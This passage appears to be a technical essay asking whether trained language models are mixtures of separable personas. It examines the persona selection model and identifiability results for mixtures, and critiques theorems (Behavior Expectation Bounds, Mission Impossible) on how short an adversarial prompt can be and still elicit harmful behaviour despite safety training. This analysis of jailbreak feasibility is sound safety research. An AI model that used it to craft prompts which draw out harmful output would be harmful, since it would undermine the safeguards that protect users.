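# Do trained language models decompose into separable latent characters?

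## The claim that a language model contains many characters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most people use these models as assistants, but the same network can also continue a novel, a court transcript or an argument on a web forum, and each time the result reads as though a particular kind of person wrote it. Researchers often say that the model contains many characters, or personas, and that a prompt selects one. Whether this is literally true matters because some theorems about what a prompt can make a model do assume that its output is a weighted mixture of distinguishable components, some well behaved and some not. Whether trained models have such components is an open question. The question is also confusing because people who agree that a model "contains characters" can mean quite different things by it.

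### What a language model computes

The network takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every possible next token. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) and explain that a program generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the sequence and running the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so the network implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text, and this assignment is called its output distribution.

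Training has two stages. Pre-training adjusts the network to predict a vast collection of books, articles, code and web pages, which produces a base model. A base model can already act as a crude assistant if it is given a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and fills in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the network further to make those lines more helpful and less harmful. The post-trained model can still continue text as a base model would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if the words were part of a programmer's notebook file.

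A language model can better predict text by many authors if it can guess who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word is "sentient", predicting the rest well depends on what else someone who believes this probably believes, and grammar and general knowledge help little with that.

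Andreas also trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots) on 10,000 generated encyclopedia articles. Each article contained ten propositions and had a single author, who belonged to one of three equally common types. A-types believe one list of propositions, B-types believe a different list, and O-types believe everything on both, including the contradictions. The articles carried no author labels. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type, close to the equal split among the original authors. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy.

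That is close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose that the two lists are equally long and share nothing, and that each token is one proposition. Each type starts with a prior weight of one third. An A-type always writes from list A and an O-type does so half the time, so after five propositions from list A, Bayes' rule gives the O-type 1/32 of the A-type's weight, and the A-type's posterior weight is 32/33. A perfect reasoner errs only when an O-type author draws all five propositions from one list, which occurs in one article out of 48. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 47/48, or just under 98%.

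Nobody has a list of the types behind real text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, let z stand for whatever state a speaker is in, emotions, beliefs and goals included, and write the distribution of human replies u in a context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The formula amounts to guessing from the context who is speaking, predicting what that person would say, and averaging over the guesses. Models have become good at guessing the speaker. The running bibliography *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023) lists several reports from 2026 of models naming the author of a short sample. One of them, by Piper, gives the necessary length as 150 words in its title. But the formula describes the human text that a base model learns to match, and it doesn't establish that the network goes through the same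 steps to make its predictions.

### From agent models to the persona selection model

Andreas cautiously claimed that, while predicting the next word, models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations influence what the model writes. Andreas did not conclude that the network as a whole has beliefs. The encyclopedia network contradicted itself across articles and behaved like a particular person only within a single article.

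In the same year the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models simulators and presented them as able to play any of a wide range of characters (Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea by contrasting a language model with an actor, who studies a single part in advance. The model instead maintains a distribution over characters, or simulacra, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They compared this to the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it and then gives up, the chatbot will name an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues also said they did not mean to imply that simulacra are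 explicitly represented inside the system, though people who quote the metaphor tend to omit this qualification.

The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in February 2026, turned the metaphor into a hypothesis about chat models. The first claim is that during pre-training, language models become predictors "capable of simulating diverse personas based on entities appearing in training data", including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. The second is that post-training "refines the LLM's model of a certain persona which we call the Assistant", so users of an AI assistant interact primarily with this persona. If both claims are true, the Assistant's traits should explain most of what the finished product does.

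A more formal version of the persona selection model uses probability. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then raises the probability of hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others. The result is a posterior distribution over personas rather than a single character, and the prompt continues to change it while the model runs. Marks and colleagues therefore do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts, or that knowing the Assistant would tell you everything about the system. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future models less persona-like. The evidence for the persona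 selection model comes largely from fine-tuning experiments.

Kang and her co-authors accept the mixture description for base models but deny that instruction-tuned models have any simple description of that kind, because the speaker's personality no longer depends much on the context. They compared seven open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on human dialogue. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well. This shows that post-training moves a model away from the distribution of human speakers, but it is weaker evidence against a mixture, since a mixture with nearly all its weight on one component would produce the same pattern.

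There is also a dispute about whether the Assistant is a persona in the same sense as the others. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers said that Claude does not role-play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, asked what, in that case, the network is doing when it writes lines for John F. Kennedy.

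### Three readings

The claim that a language model decomposes into characters can be statistical, mechanistic or behavioural. The statistical claim is that the model's output distribution can be written as a mixture, which means choosing a component at random with fixed weights and then drawing the whole text from it. The mechanistic claim is that the network represents the components internally and weighs them against each other as it computes. The behavioural claim is only that the model's behaviour falls into distinct types, with little in between.

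Suppose a shop answers complaints by letter. In the simplest arrangement, it employs a warm clerk and a stern clerk and tosses a coin to decide which of them handles each customer's whole exchange. All three readings are true of this shop, but with small changes to the staffing, only one remains true.

Suppose that a single clerk handles every exchange, and that the exchanges vary smoothly in warmth, with most of them lukewarm. The archive can still be split into a cooler half and a warmer half, and tossing a coin to pick a half, then drawing an exchange from it at random, would describe the archive exactly. The statistical reading therefore holds, even though the clerk never chose between two styles and most of the exchanges are close to the dividing line.

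In another version of the example, the clerk has two former managers, one warm and one stern. Before writing each letter, the clerk imagines what each manager would have written, decides how much weight to give each, and writes something in between. The mechanistic reading holds here, since the clerk does represent two characters and weigh them. But neither manager would have written any of these letters, so the archive can't be reproduced by combining letters from the two managers. A customer sees a single intermediate style that is sometimes slightly warmer and sometimes slightly sterner.

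The clerk might instead follow a written rule to send the friendly form letter until the customer mentions a lawyer, and the stiff one after that. Every letter would then clearly belong to one of two types, as the behavioural reading requires. But the clerk has no characters in mind, and many exchanges would start friendly and end stiff, which wouldn't happen if each correspondent were always friendly or always stiff.

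The exchanges in this last shop still form a mixture if we add a third pile for those that switch. A fix like this is always available, because any distribution over texts is a mixture of single texts, each weighted by its probability. The statistical reading therefore makes a substantive claim only once we specify what may count as a component, for instance a character that keeps its traits for the length of a text. Even then, the components need not be people. In the forum discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?*, one participant defines personas as the distinct processes that generated the training text, and accepts that "wikipedia article" is then a persona. Another replies that the circumstances in which a document was written are not obviously the same as traits that shape goals and values.

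Some researchers explicitly separate the readings. *R²A* (2026), a proposal for fitting a model's persona to its task, describes behaviour as the selection of a persona state followed by its realisation, and calls this a functional decomposition that does not require separate modules. Marks and colleagues give an example of how different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. A network can voice Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and post-training teaches it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to voice an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying.

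### Looking inside the network

Researchers try to tell such cases apart by examining activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Beckmann and Butlin explain that in a transformer, each token becomes a vector that successive layers update, while a mechanism called attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. Much current work treats meaningful properties as directions in the space of these vectors, so that how far a vector extends along a direction reflects how strongly the property is present. Andreas discusses an early result that involved a single unit rather than a direction. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, the value of this unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, although the network had not been trained on star ratings.

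Such a correlation might not be causal, so researchers also intervene on the model's internal state. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. Holding the review unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In the encyclopedia experiment, Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-type articles, and it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports steering in a modern base model, OLMo-3 7B, where directions for four personas appeared early in pre-training and remained stable. Successful steering shows that behaviour can be adjusted along a direction, but it does not establish a mixture, which requires alternatives whose weights add up to one.

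### Separable, stable, measurable

Three tests apply to any proposed set of components, on whichever reading.

Components are separable if an observer who sees text from one of them can tell which one it came from, with growing confidence as the text gets longer. Separability is usually measured by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to text drawn from the first, which is zero when the two are identical. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) offers a rough behavioural measure. Given posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas, a classifier picked the right one of 43 personas 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. The personas clearly affected the text, but the classifier still got most texts wrong. Since the experimenters had assigned the personas, the result shows that a model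 can produce partly distinguishable text from 43 different instructions, but not that it had 43 components before it received them.

A component is stable if it remains the same component when the topic, task or length of the conversation changes, though its behaviour may vary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends, but whose way of responding to each situation stays constant. An inconsistency counts as a failure of stability only if the context had already settled who was speaking. Kang and colleagues observe that a prompt naming a few demographic traits fits a great many people, so two runs may produce conflicting biographies simply because they describe different people who fit the prompt.

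Components are measurable if some procedure, applied to outputs or activations, gives their weights and the distances between them, and if different procedures roughly agree. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a model's expected expression of a persona as the average score its sampled answers receive for that persona, given a question and a system prompt. This score can be low under the default prompt and high when the prompt asks for the persona, so a single score is weak evidence of the persona's prior weight. Different sets of answers can also produce the same average. If a model scores 0.1 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1, one answer in ten may be wholly sycophantic and the rest not at all, as we would expect from a mixture, or every answer may be slightly sycophantic, as we would expect from a single blended character.

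## What the elicitation bounds assume

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023; revised version 2024) also starts from an average behaviour score, and proves theorems about how much text it takes to bring out unwanted behaviour in a language model. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, assumes that the model is a mixture of components. The framework is still useful for deciding whether real models contain characters, because the proofs are short and show exactly what the components must be like for the results to hold.

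### Scores, components and Bayes' rule

For a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence s has a score B(s) between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). A model's expected score is the average over the sentences it would produce, with no prompt or after a particular one. Wolf and colleagues assume that true scores exist, but acknowledge that real judgements can be ambiguous and can depend on more than one sentence. Their guarantees cover only the next sentence, so a model could count as misbehaving even if it apologised in the sentence after.

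They then write the model's output distribution as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an unwanted component and P₊ is everything else. Their justification is that training text comes from many sources, each with its own distribution. We can sort any such list of sources into a worse-behaved group and a better-behaved one, and the weighted average of each group is again a distribution. Nothing so far restricts the model, since even the lukewarm clerk's letters could be split in this way.

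The weights α and 1 − α apply to whole texts. Once there is a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the unwanted component the posterior weight

w(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · (P₊(s)/P₋(s))).

The next sentence then comes from P₋ (given the prompt) with probability w(s), and from P₊ (given the prompt) otherwise. The odds that it comes from P₋, the unwanted component, start at α to 1 − α, and the prompt multiplies them by P₋(s)/P₊(s). A prompt a thousand times more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the odds a thousandfold, however low they started.

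### How long the prompt has to be

Two more quantities describe the components. The first is the distinguishability, β. The KL divergence between what P₋ and P₊ would write next, averaged over n-sentence texts drawn from P₋, must exceed β for every n. The second is γ, a negative number that the expected score of P₋ must not exceed after any prompt.

By Theorem 1, if a model has a decomposition with these properties, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of length

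(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

in sentences, after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose that α = e⁻²⁴, so that the unwanted component accounts for about one unprompted text in 26 billion, and that ε = 0.1. The three logarithms are 24, 2.3 and 1.4, and they sum to 27.7. The bound is then about 3.5 sentences if β = 8 and about 28 if β = 1. If β = 8 and each sentence contributes exactly that much, the odds in favour of the unwanted component start at 1 to 26 billion and rise to about 1 to 9 million after one sentence and 1 to 3,000 after two. They are even after three sentences and 3,000 to 1 after four.

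The length depends much more on β than on how rare the component is. Making the component another thousand times rarer would increase the sum by only 6.9, which adds less than one sentence at β = 8.

### What the proof needs

The proof draws k sentences from P₋. The average log-ratio between their probabilities under P₋ and P₊ is the sum of the k average divergences, so it exceeds kβ, and at least one text s must have a log-ratio at least as large as this average. By Bayes' rule, a large ratio gives P₋ a posterior weight close to one. After s, the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 · ((1 − α)/α) · (P₊(s)/P₋(s)). The last step is that P₋ itself scores no higher than γ.

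If α is zero, the Bayesian step fails, because no evidence can raise odds of zero. α is the weight of a distribution over whole texts, and it can be zero even if the model gives every possible text some probability and every sentence a fair chance of being bad. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and make each sentence rude independently with probability 0.1. No prompt can change how this model behaves. A component that is always rude would produce n rude sentences in a row with certainty, but the model does so with probability 0.1ⁿ, so the component's weight can't exceed 0.1ⁿ. Since this holds for every n, the weight is zero. If the model can only handle texts of N sentences, the weight is 0.1ᴺ and the bound exceeds N sentences, so it guarantees nothing.

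Wolf and colleagues write in their abstract that, within the limits of the framework, the result covers "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". The rude model shows that these limits matter a great deal, because the probability has to belong to a component that persists through the text.

The first step of the proof fails if the divergence between the components shrinks too quickly as the text grows, because the log-ratio may then level off before it reaches 27.7. Wolf and colleagues show that the divergence can fall below a constant β, as long as it stays above β/n^η after n sentences for some η between 0 and 1. The total then still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η), but the prompt has to be longer. With β = 1 and η = ½, the example needs about 210 sentences instead of 28. If the divergence fell as 1/n², the total would never reach 1.7, and this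 step would fail. How evidence accumulates in a trained model has to be measured by experiment.

Even then, the model would not be safe. Since αP₋ is part of P, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. The average log-ratio between P₋ and the whole model is therefore at most log 1/α, however long the text. Over n sentences that leaves at most (log 1/α)/n per sentence on average, so at some point in a long text the model's next-sentence distribution must come close to that of P₋. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, then guarantees a prompt shorter than 2(log 1/α)/ε² sentences that brings the expected score below γ + ε. In the example this bound is 4,800 sentences, far more than 28, but it doesn't depend on β. The distinguishability assumption provides a short prompt. If P₊ drifts towards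 P₋ as rude text accumulates, the supposedly well-behaved component has become rude too.

The result therefore depends mostly on γ. Without it the last step of the proof fails, because the model can converge on P₋ while P₋ is behaving well. The definition requires P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt, including a request for a recipe or a page of courteous letters. The proof uses only the weaker condition that P₋ keeps behaving badly after text it could have produced itself. Even this condition excludes many recognisable characters. For example, someone who is rude about politics but charming about gardening fails it as soon as their own conversation turns to gardening.

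In terms of the three tests, β requires separability and γ requires stability. The bound gives a specific number of sentences only if someone can measure α, β and γ.

These conditions are sufficient for elicitation but not necessary. Suppose a model can change character mid-text. A rude speaker produces only rude sentences and a polite one only polite sentences, but the speaker has a 1% chance of switching before each new sentence. No component with a fixed weight stays rude indefinitely, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Yet a single rude sentence shows that the current speaker is rude, so the next sentence will be rude with probability 99%. Eliciting bad behaviour with a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has the components the theorem describes.

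### Measurements with stand-ins

Wolf and colleagues tried to find realistic values for the parameters. They say there is no natural way to extract the true components of a language model, so they used other models as stand-ins. They used Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model from Meta, to represent P₊. To represent P₋, they fine-tuned a copy of it on statements that express the negative side of a trait, agreeableness in the main example.

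They estimated the divergence from the first eight tokens of the continuation. It stayed between about 20 and 30 as the text from the stand-in grew longer, and they took these values as β and an upper bound, β′. The variance of the log-ratio, which they call σ², grew by no more than about 50 per sentence. For a second trait, opposition to immigration, the divergence was a little over half as large. At β = 20, the bound in the worked example would fall to 1.4 sentences.

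The theorems about text that already favours good behaviour use the upper bound and the variance. If an aligning instruction of m sentences comes first, Theorem 2 adds (β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1 sentences to the required length, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a ten-sentence instruction and δ = 0.1, the measured values give about 20 extra sentences. Theorem 3 covers conversations, in which the assistant's own well-behaved replies count as evidence against the unwanted component in much the same way. Both theorems need stronger assumptions than Theorem 1, including that the components remain distinguishable after any opening that ends with a badly behaved sentence.

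Theorem 4 covers the simple defence of sampling n replies and keeping the one with the best score. According to the theorem, this adds only (log n)/β sentences, or less than one sentence for a thousand replies at β = 8. But the proof treats the best of n draws from P₋ as a single draw. If one in ten sentences from P₋ were acceptable, the best of a hundred would almost always be acceptable. The result therefore holds only if P₋ produces almost no acceptable sentences, which is a stronger condition than a low average score.

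In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues used the chat model to represent the whole mixture P and compared it with a different stand-in for P₋, trained on the same statements in another arrangement. This time the divergence fell as the text grew. They fitted a straight line to the divergence over the first three sentences and took log 1/α from its intercept and β from its slope, which gave a log(1/α)/β of 3. By this estimate, the unwanted component should overtake the rest after about three sentences. They also labelled the chat model's replies good or bad by hand, and the share of good replies fell at a similar length. An aligning instruction delayed the fall by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they report values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β.

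The base model, Llama 2 13B, produced bad replies after a single sentence. Its fitted β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. To explain this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, may make bad behaviour less probable but more distinguishable. If so, it would lower α, which lengthens the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, and raise β, which shortens it.

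### What a stand-in can show

The defence of the method is that components are distributions over different parts of the training data, so if the original model trained on text like the fine-tuning statements, a model tuned on those statements should resemble the corresponding component. This is reasonable, but fine-tuning can also create a distribution to which the original model gave hardly any weight.

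We can check this with the limit derived above, that a model's total divergence from one of its components never exceeds log 1/α. In the first experiment, the divergence between the stand-in and the chat model stayed at about 20 or more per sentence. If the stand-in were a component of the chat model, α would have to be about e⁻²⁰⁰ or smaller after ten such sentences. The stand-in is therefore not a component of the chat model in any useful sense. The measured β shows that two closely related models can stay far apart, but it doesn't show that one model contains two such distributions.

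The fitted line in the second experiment has a milder version of the same problem. If it starts at 24 and falls by 8 per sentence, which matches the reported ratio of 3, the divergences at the first three steps are 24, 16 and 8, for a total of 48. But if log 1/α were 24, as the starting height suggests, the total could not exceed 24. An exact mixture with this stand-in as a component would need an α of e⁻⁴⁸ or less. Wolf and colleagues warn that their values are approximate, because the stand-in is not the true component and the formula behind the fit gives only an upper limit.

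The shape of the decline also doesn't show whether the model has separate characters. With two components and a constant β, the divergence for the next sentence should stay near β until the odds are about even, and then collapse. This experiment averaged over ten texts that reach even odds at different points, which could smooth the collapse into a slope. But a model without separate characters could also produce a slope. For example, each text might have its own rate of rudeness, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which the model infers as it reads. After n rude sentences and no polite ones, the next sentence is rude with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the model converges on complete rudeness even though the possible speakers form a continuum.

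I think the safest conclusion from the experiments is that an assistant model can, within a few sentences, start to behave more like a related model that behaves badly.

 A mixture predicts this, and so do several other accounts.

Wolf and colleagues look for more direct support in the activations of the smaller Llama models. They trained a classifier to tell good statements from bad ones, across 100 kinds of behaviour, using the activations at each statement's last token. Its average accuracy was 95.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 95.6% in the 13-billion-parameter one. This shows that the activations encode whether a statement is good or bad, but they could do so even if the model voiced only one character.

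To get from these clusters to a mixture, Wolf and colleagues split an activation vector into a bad part and a remainder. The network's last layer converts the vector into a score for each possible next token, and softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. They expand the exponential as a series and assign the terms that involve only the bad part to P₋ and the rest to P₊. For a token whose score has a bad part x, the terms assigned to P₋ add up to eˣ − 1 before rescaling. This is negative whenever x is negative, and a probability can't be negative. The split also applies to a single next token, whereas Bayesian reweighting requires components that last for a whole text. They leave for future work whether real output distributions decompose in the way they assume.

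### Replacing the weighted sum

Because softmax exponentiates, adding scores inside the network multiplies probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) builds on this by combining personas through logarithmic pooling. The model's probability for an outcome is proportional to the product of the personas' probabilities, each raised to the power of that persona's weight. For example, if two personas have equal weight, and one would make a rude remark with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.001, a mixture makes the remark 45% of the time. The logarithmic pool makes it only about 9% of the time, because a near-zero probability from one persona can make the product very small.

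Lee and colleagues argue against the weighted sum using a measure of welfare, by which a persona does well if the combined model tends to produce outcomes to which that persona gives high probability. They prove that in a weighted sum, some personas can gain from the combination only if others lose, whereas in a logarithmic pool with three or more possible outcomes, they can all gain. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool if the personas are supposed to form a stable coalition. It is a weaker reason for a model that learned to imitate many unconnected authors, because they had no need to benefit from being combined.

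Logarithmic pools are no harder to find than mixtures. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct personas from two up, even with some chosen in advance. They add that these personas need not correspond to anything identifiable in a trained model.

Lee and colleagues also derive a version of the "Waluigi effect", an informal name for the observation that training a model towards a trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. If the weight of a benevolent persona rises while the combined distribution stays almost the same, some opposed persona must gain weight to compensate. This result depends mostly on the requirement that the distribution stay almost the same. They defend that requirement by pointing to the penalties that keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting point,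 but safety training is meant to change what the model does. They also analyze only one step of generation at a time, so their analysis has no counterpart to the Bayesian reweighting by a prompt and gives no bound on prompt length.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) does not model characters. It divides a prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (how the request is worded), and it considers whole answers instead of single sentences. It assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that some harmful answers remain possible after safety training. From these and some further assumptions, it derives a lower bound on the probability that rewording the request will produce a harmful answer. Its framework includes a mixture of prompts on harmful and harmless subjects, but not a mixture of characters.

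The assumption that harmful answers survive safety training plays a similar role to the requirement that α be above zero, and it is easier to test. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which safety-trained models gave harmful answers to direct requests when only the sampling settings changed. Sudden shifts in behaviour don't require characters either, since *Blink of an eye* (2025) presents a theory of them without distributional assumptions.

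## When a mixture has only one decomposition

The elicitation bounds apply only if a model has a decomposition with the right properties. Finding some decomposition is easy, but the same model can have more than one. Suppose a model writes texts of a single token, A or B, each with probability 0.5. We can describe it as an equal mixture of a component that always writes A and one that always writes B, or as an equal mixture of a component that writes A 80% of the time and one that writes A 20% of the time. Both descriptions are exact, so we couldn't choose between them from any number of one-token texts.

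We can distinguish the two descriptions using longer texts, as long as the same component writes the whole text. If each component draws its tokens independently, the text AA has probability 0.50 under the first description. Under the second, one component writes AA with probability 0.64 and the other with probability 0.04, so the average is 0.34. But a model that writes AA 34% of the time also has other decompositions, such as the trivial one with a separate component for each of the four possible texts.

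Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a model "can always be written as a sum of components". They also point out that the model's expected score is the weighted average of its components' scores, so in any split into two, one component behaves at least as well as the whole model and the other at least as badly. This would be true even if we split texts by whether they had an odd or even number of words.

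### Splitting a model by an event

A general recipe is to choose an event E that is either true or false of a whole text, such as "it contains a harmful sentence". If P(E), the probability that an unprompted text satisfies E, is strictly between 0 and 1, the probability of any text t is

P(t) = P(E) · P(t | E) + P(not E) · P(t | not E).

This is a mixture in which P₋ is the model restricted to texts with a harmful sentence, P₊ is the model restricted to texts without one, and α is P(E). After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives P₋ the posterior weight

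w(s) = P(E) · P(s | E) / P(s) = P(E | s).

So the posterior weight is the probability that a text beginning with s contains a harmful sentence. A prompt strengthens the "harmful component" exactly when it makes a harmful sentence more likely, so the mixture adds no information beyond the model's probabilities.

We can check which conditions of the bounds this split meets by using another model that ignores its prompt, like the rude one in the previous section. This model writes texts of 100 sentences and makes each sentence harmful with probability 0.01. As a result, 63% of its texts contain a harmful sentence, so α is 0.63. A bound would be ruled out if α were zero, but it is far above that here.

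The proof uses distinguishability to find a text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. In this example, one harmful sentence is enough, because it has probability zero under P₊ and so raises the posterior weight of P₋ to 1. But the formal definition of distinguishability fits this example awkwardly, because the KL divergence for the next sentence is infinite until a harmful sentence appears and undefined afterwards, when the text so far has probability zero under P₊.

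The requirement that the bad component behave badly after every prompt clearly fails. Once a harmful sentence has appeared, E is already true, so P₋ has a posterior weight of 1 but continues exactly as the whole model would, with a 1% chance that the next sentence is harmful. The weight therefore doesn't help predict what the model will do next. Before a harmful sentence appears, P₋ guarantees only that one will come eventually, and its first sentence is harmful 1.6% of the time (0.01/0.63). If harmless sentences score +1 and harmful ones −1, the supposedly bad component has an expected score of about 0.97 at the start of a text, but the bound requires a negative number.

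We could instead choose the event "every sentence is harmful". P₋ then writes only harmful sentences, which is enough for the proof. But α falls to 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the bound exceeds the length of the text, as it did for the rude model.

For a model that does respond to its prompt, this second event leads to a result much like Theorem 1 by a shorter route. Let α be the probability that an unprompted text consists of N harmful sentences. Then α is the product of N factors, each the probability that a sentence is harmful if all the earlier ones were. The largest factor must be at least α^(1/N). If α = e⁻²⁴ and N = 240, this is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, so after some run of fewer than 240 harmful sentences, the next one is harmful with a probability of at least 90%. The argument assumes only that long unbroken runs of harm are not too improbable, which would be true of a model with a persistent bad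 character but also of one that tends to carry on as it began.

### Restrictions that leave one answer

A decomposition of a mixture is informative only if something rules out the other possible decompositions. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied which restrictions on the components do this. They call the mixtures of a family of distributions identifiable if two mixtures can be equal only when they have the same components with the same weights, regardless of order.

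Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that mixtures of finitely many normal distributions, or bell curves, are identifiable. This is no longer true if we allow infinitely many components. For example, a bell curve with variance 2 is the average of infinitely many bell curves with variance 1 whose centres follow a bell curve with variance 1. The same data could therefore come from one component or infinitely many.

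Yakowitz and Spragins found the exact condition in 1968, and Yakowitz restates it in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (1969). Finite mixtures from a family are identifiable if and only if the members of the family are linearly independent, meaning that no member is a weighted sum of others, even if negative weights are allowed. If two different mixtures are equal, subtracting one from the other gives a linear relation between their components. Conversely, moving the negative terms of any linear relation to the other side and rescaling gives two different mixtures that are equal. The four components in the opening example are linearly dependent, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2) + (0.2, 0.8).

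Yakowitz lists several families whose mixtures have only one decomposition, including the normal, Poisson and Cauchy distributions. Uniform distributions lack this property, because a number drawn evenly from the range 0 to 2 could come from one component or from an equal mixture of two, one covering 0 to 1 and the other 1 to 2. We therefore can't always determine the number of uniform components, even if we know the distribution of the data exactly.

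### Several observations from each character

Results about repeated observations are more relevant to text. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) considered people who each belong to one of r hidden classes and have several observed variables, such as answers to yes-or-no questions. The variables can have any distributions but must be independent within a class, so once we know someone's class, their answer to one question doesn't help us predict their answer to another.

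Two observations are never enough to determine the classes. An equal mixture of components that write A 80% and 20% of the time gives AA and BB probability 0.34 each, and AB and BA 0.16 each. The same four probabilities come from mixing a component that writes A 70% of the time, with weight 9/13, and one that writes A 5% of the time, with weight 4/13. A third token distinguishes the two mixtures, since AAA has probability 0.26 under the first and about 0.24 under the second.

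Allman and her co-authors used a theorem of Joseph Kruskal to show that three observations are often enough. If the three variables can take κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ values, the classes are generically identifiable when

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

"Generically" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen parameters are almost surely identifiable. One exception is two classes with identical distributions, because we can shift weight from one to the other without changing the mixture. This is a simple case of the link between identifiability and separability. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) studies that link in the same setting.

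With more than three variables, we can sort them into three groups and treat each group as a single variable with many values. Allman and colleagues use this to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough for r characters, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a thousand characters, 21 questions would be enough, or three tokens if each observation were a token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

These numbers, which seem very encouraging for the mixture view of language models, depend on knowing r, the number of characters, in advance. Suppose we don't know r for our texts of As and Bs. Two equally common characters who write A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same frequencies of three-token texts as three characters: one who always writes A (18% of texts), one who always writes B (18%) and one who tosses a fair coin for each token (64%). For example, AA has probability 0.34 and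 AAA has probability 0.26 in both cases.

There need not be distinct characters. If each text's speaker writes A with a probability p drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8/9, three-token texts again have the same frequencies. This distribution is almost flat between 0 and 1, so the speakers form a continuum with no gaps. In general, the frequencies of n-token texts depend only on the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ), and many distributions share those moments.

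A mixture model can have fewer free parameters than the data has dimensions and still lack a unique solution. Allman and colleagues discuss an example in which Goodman fitted three classes to four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 free parameters, and the observed frequencies can vary in 15 dimensions. But the frequencies that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings usually fit equally well.

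### Long texts and de Finetti's theorem

*On identifiability of mixtures of independent distribution laws* (2014) shows that if the number of hidden types is unlimited, their distribution is never identifiable from finitely many categorical variables. This is consistent with the result of Allman and colleagues, who limit the number of types. With infinitely many variables, the distribution can become identifiable even without that limit.

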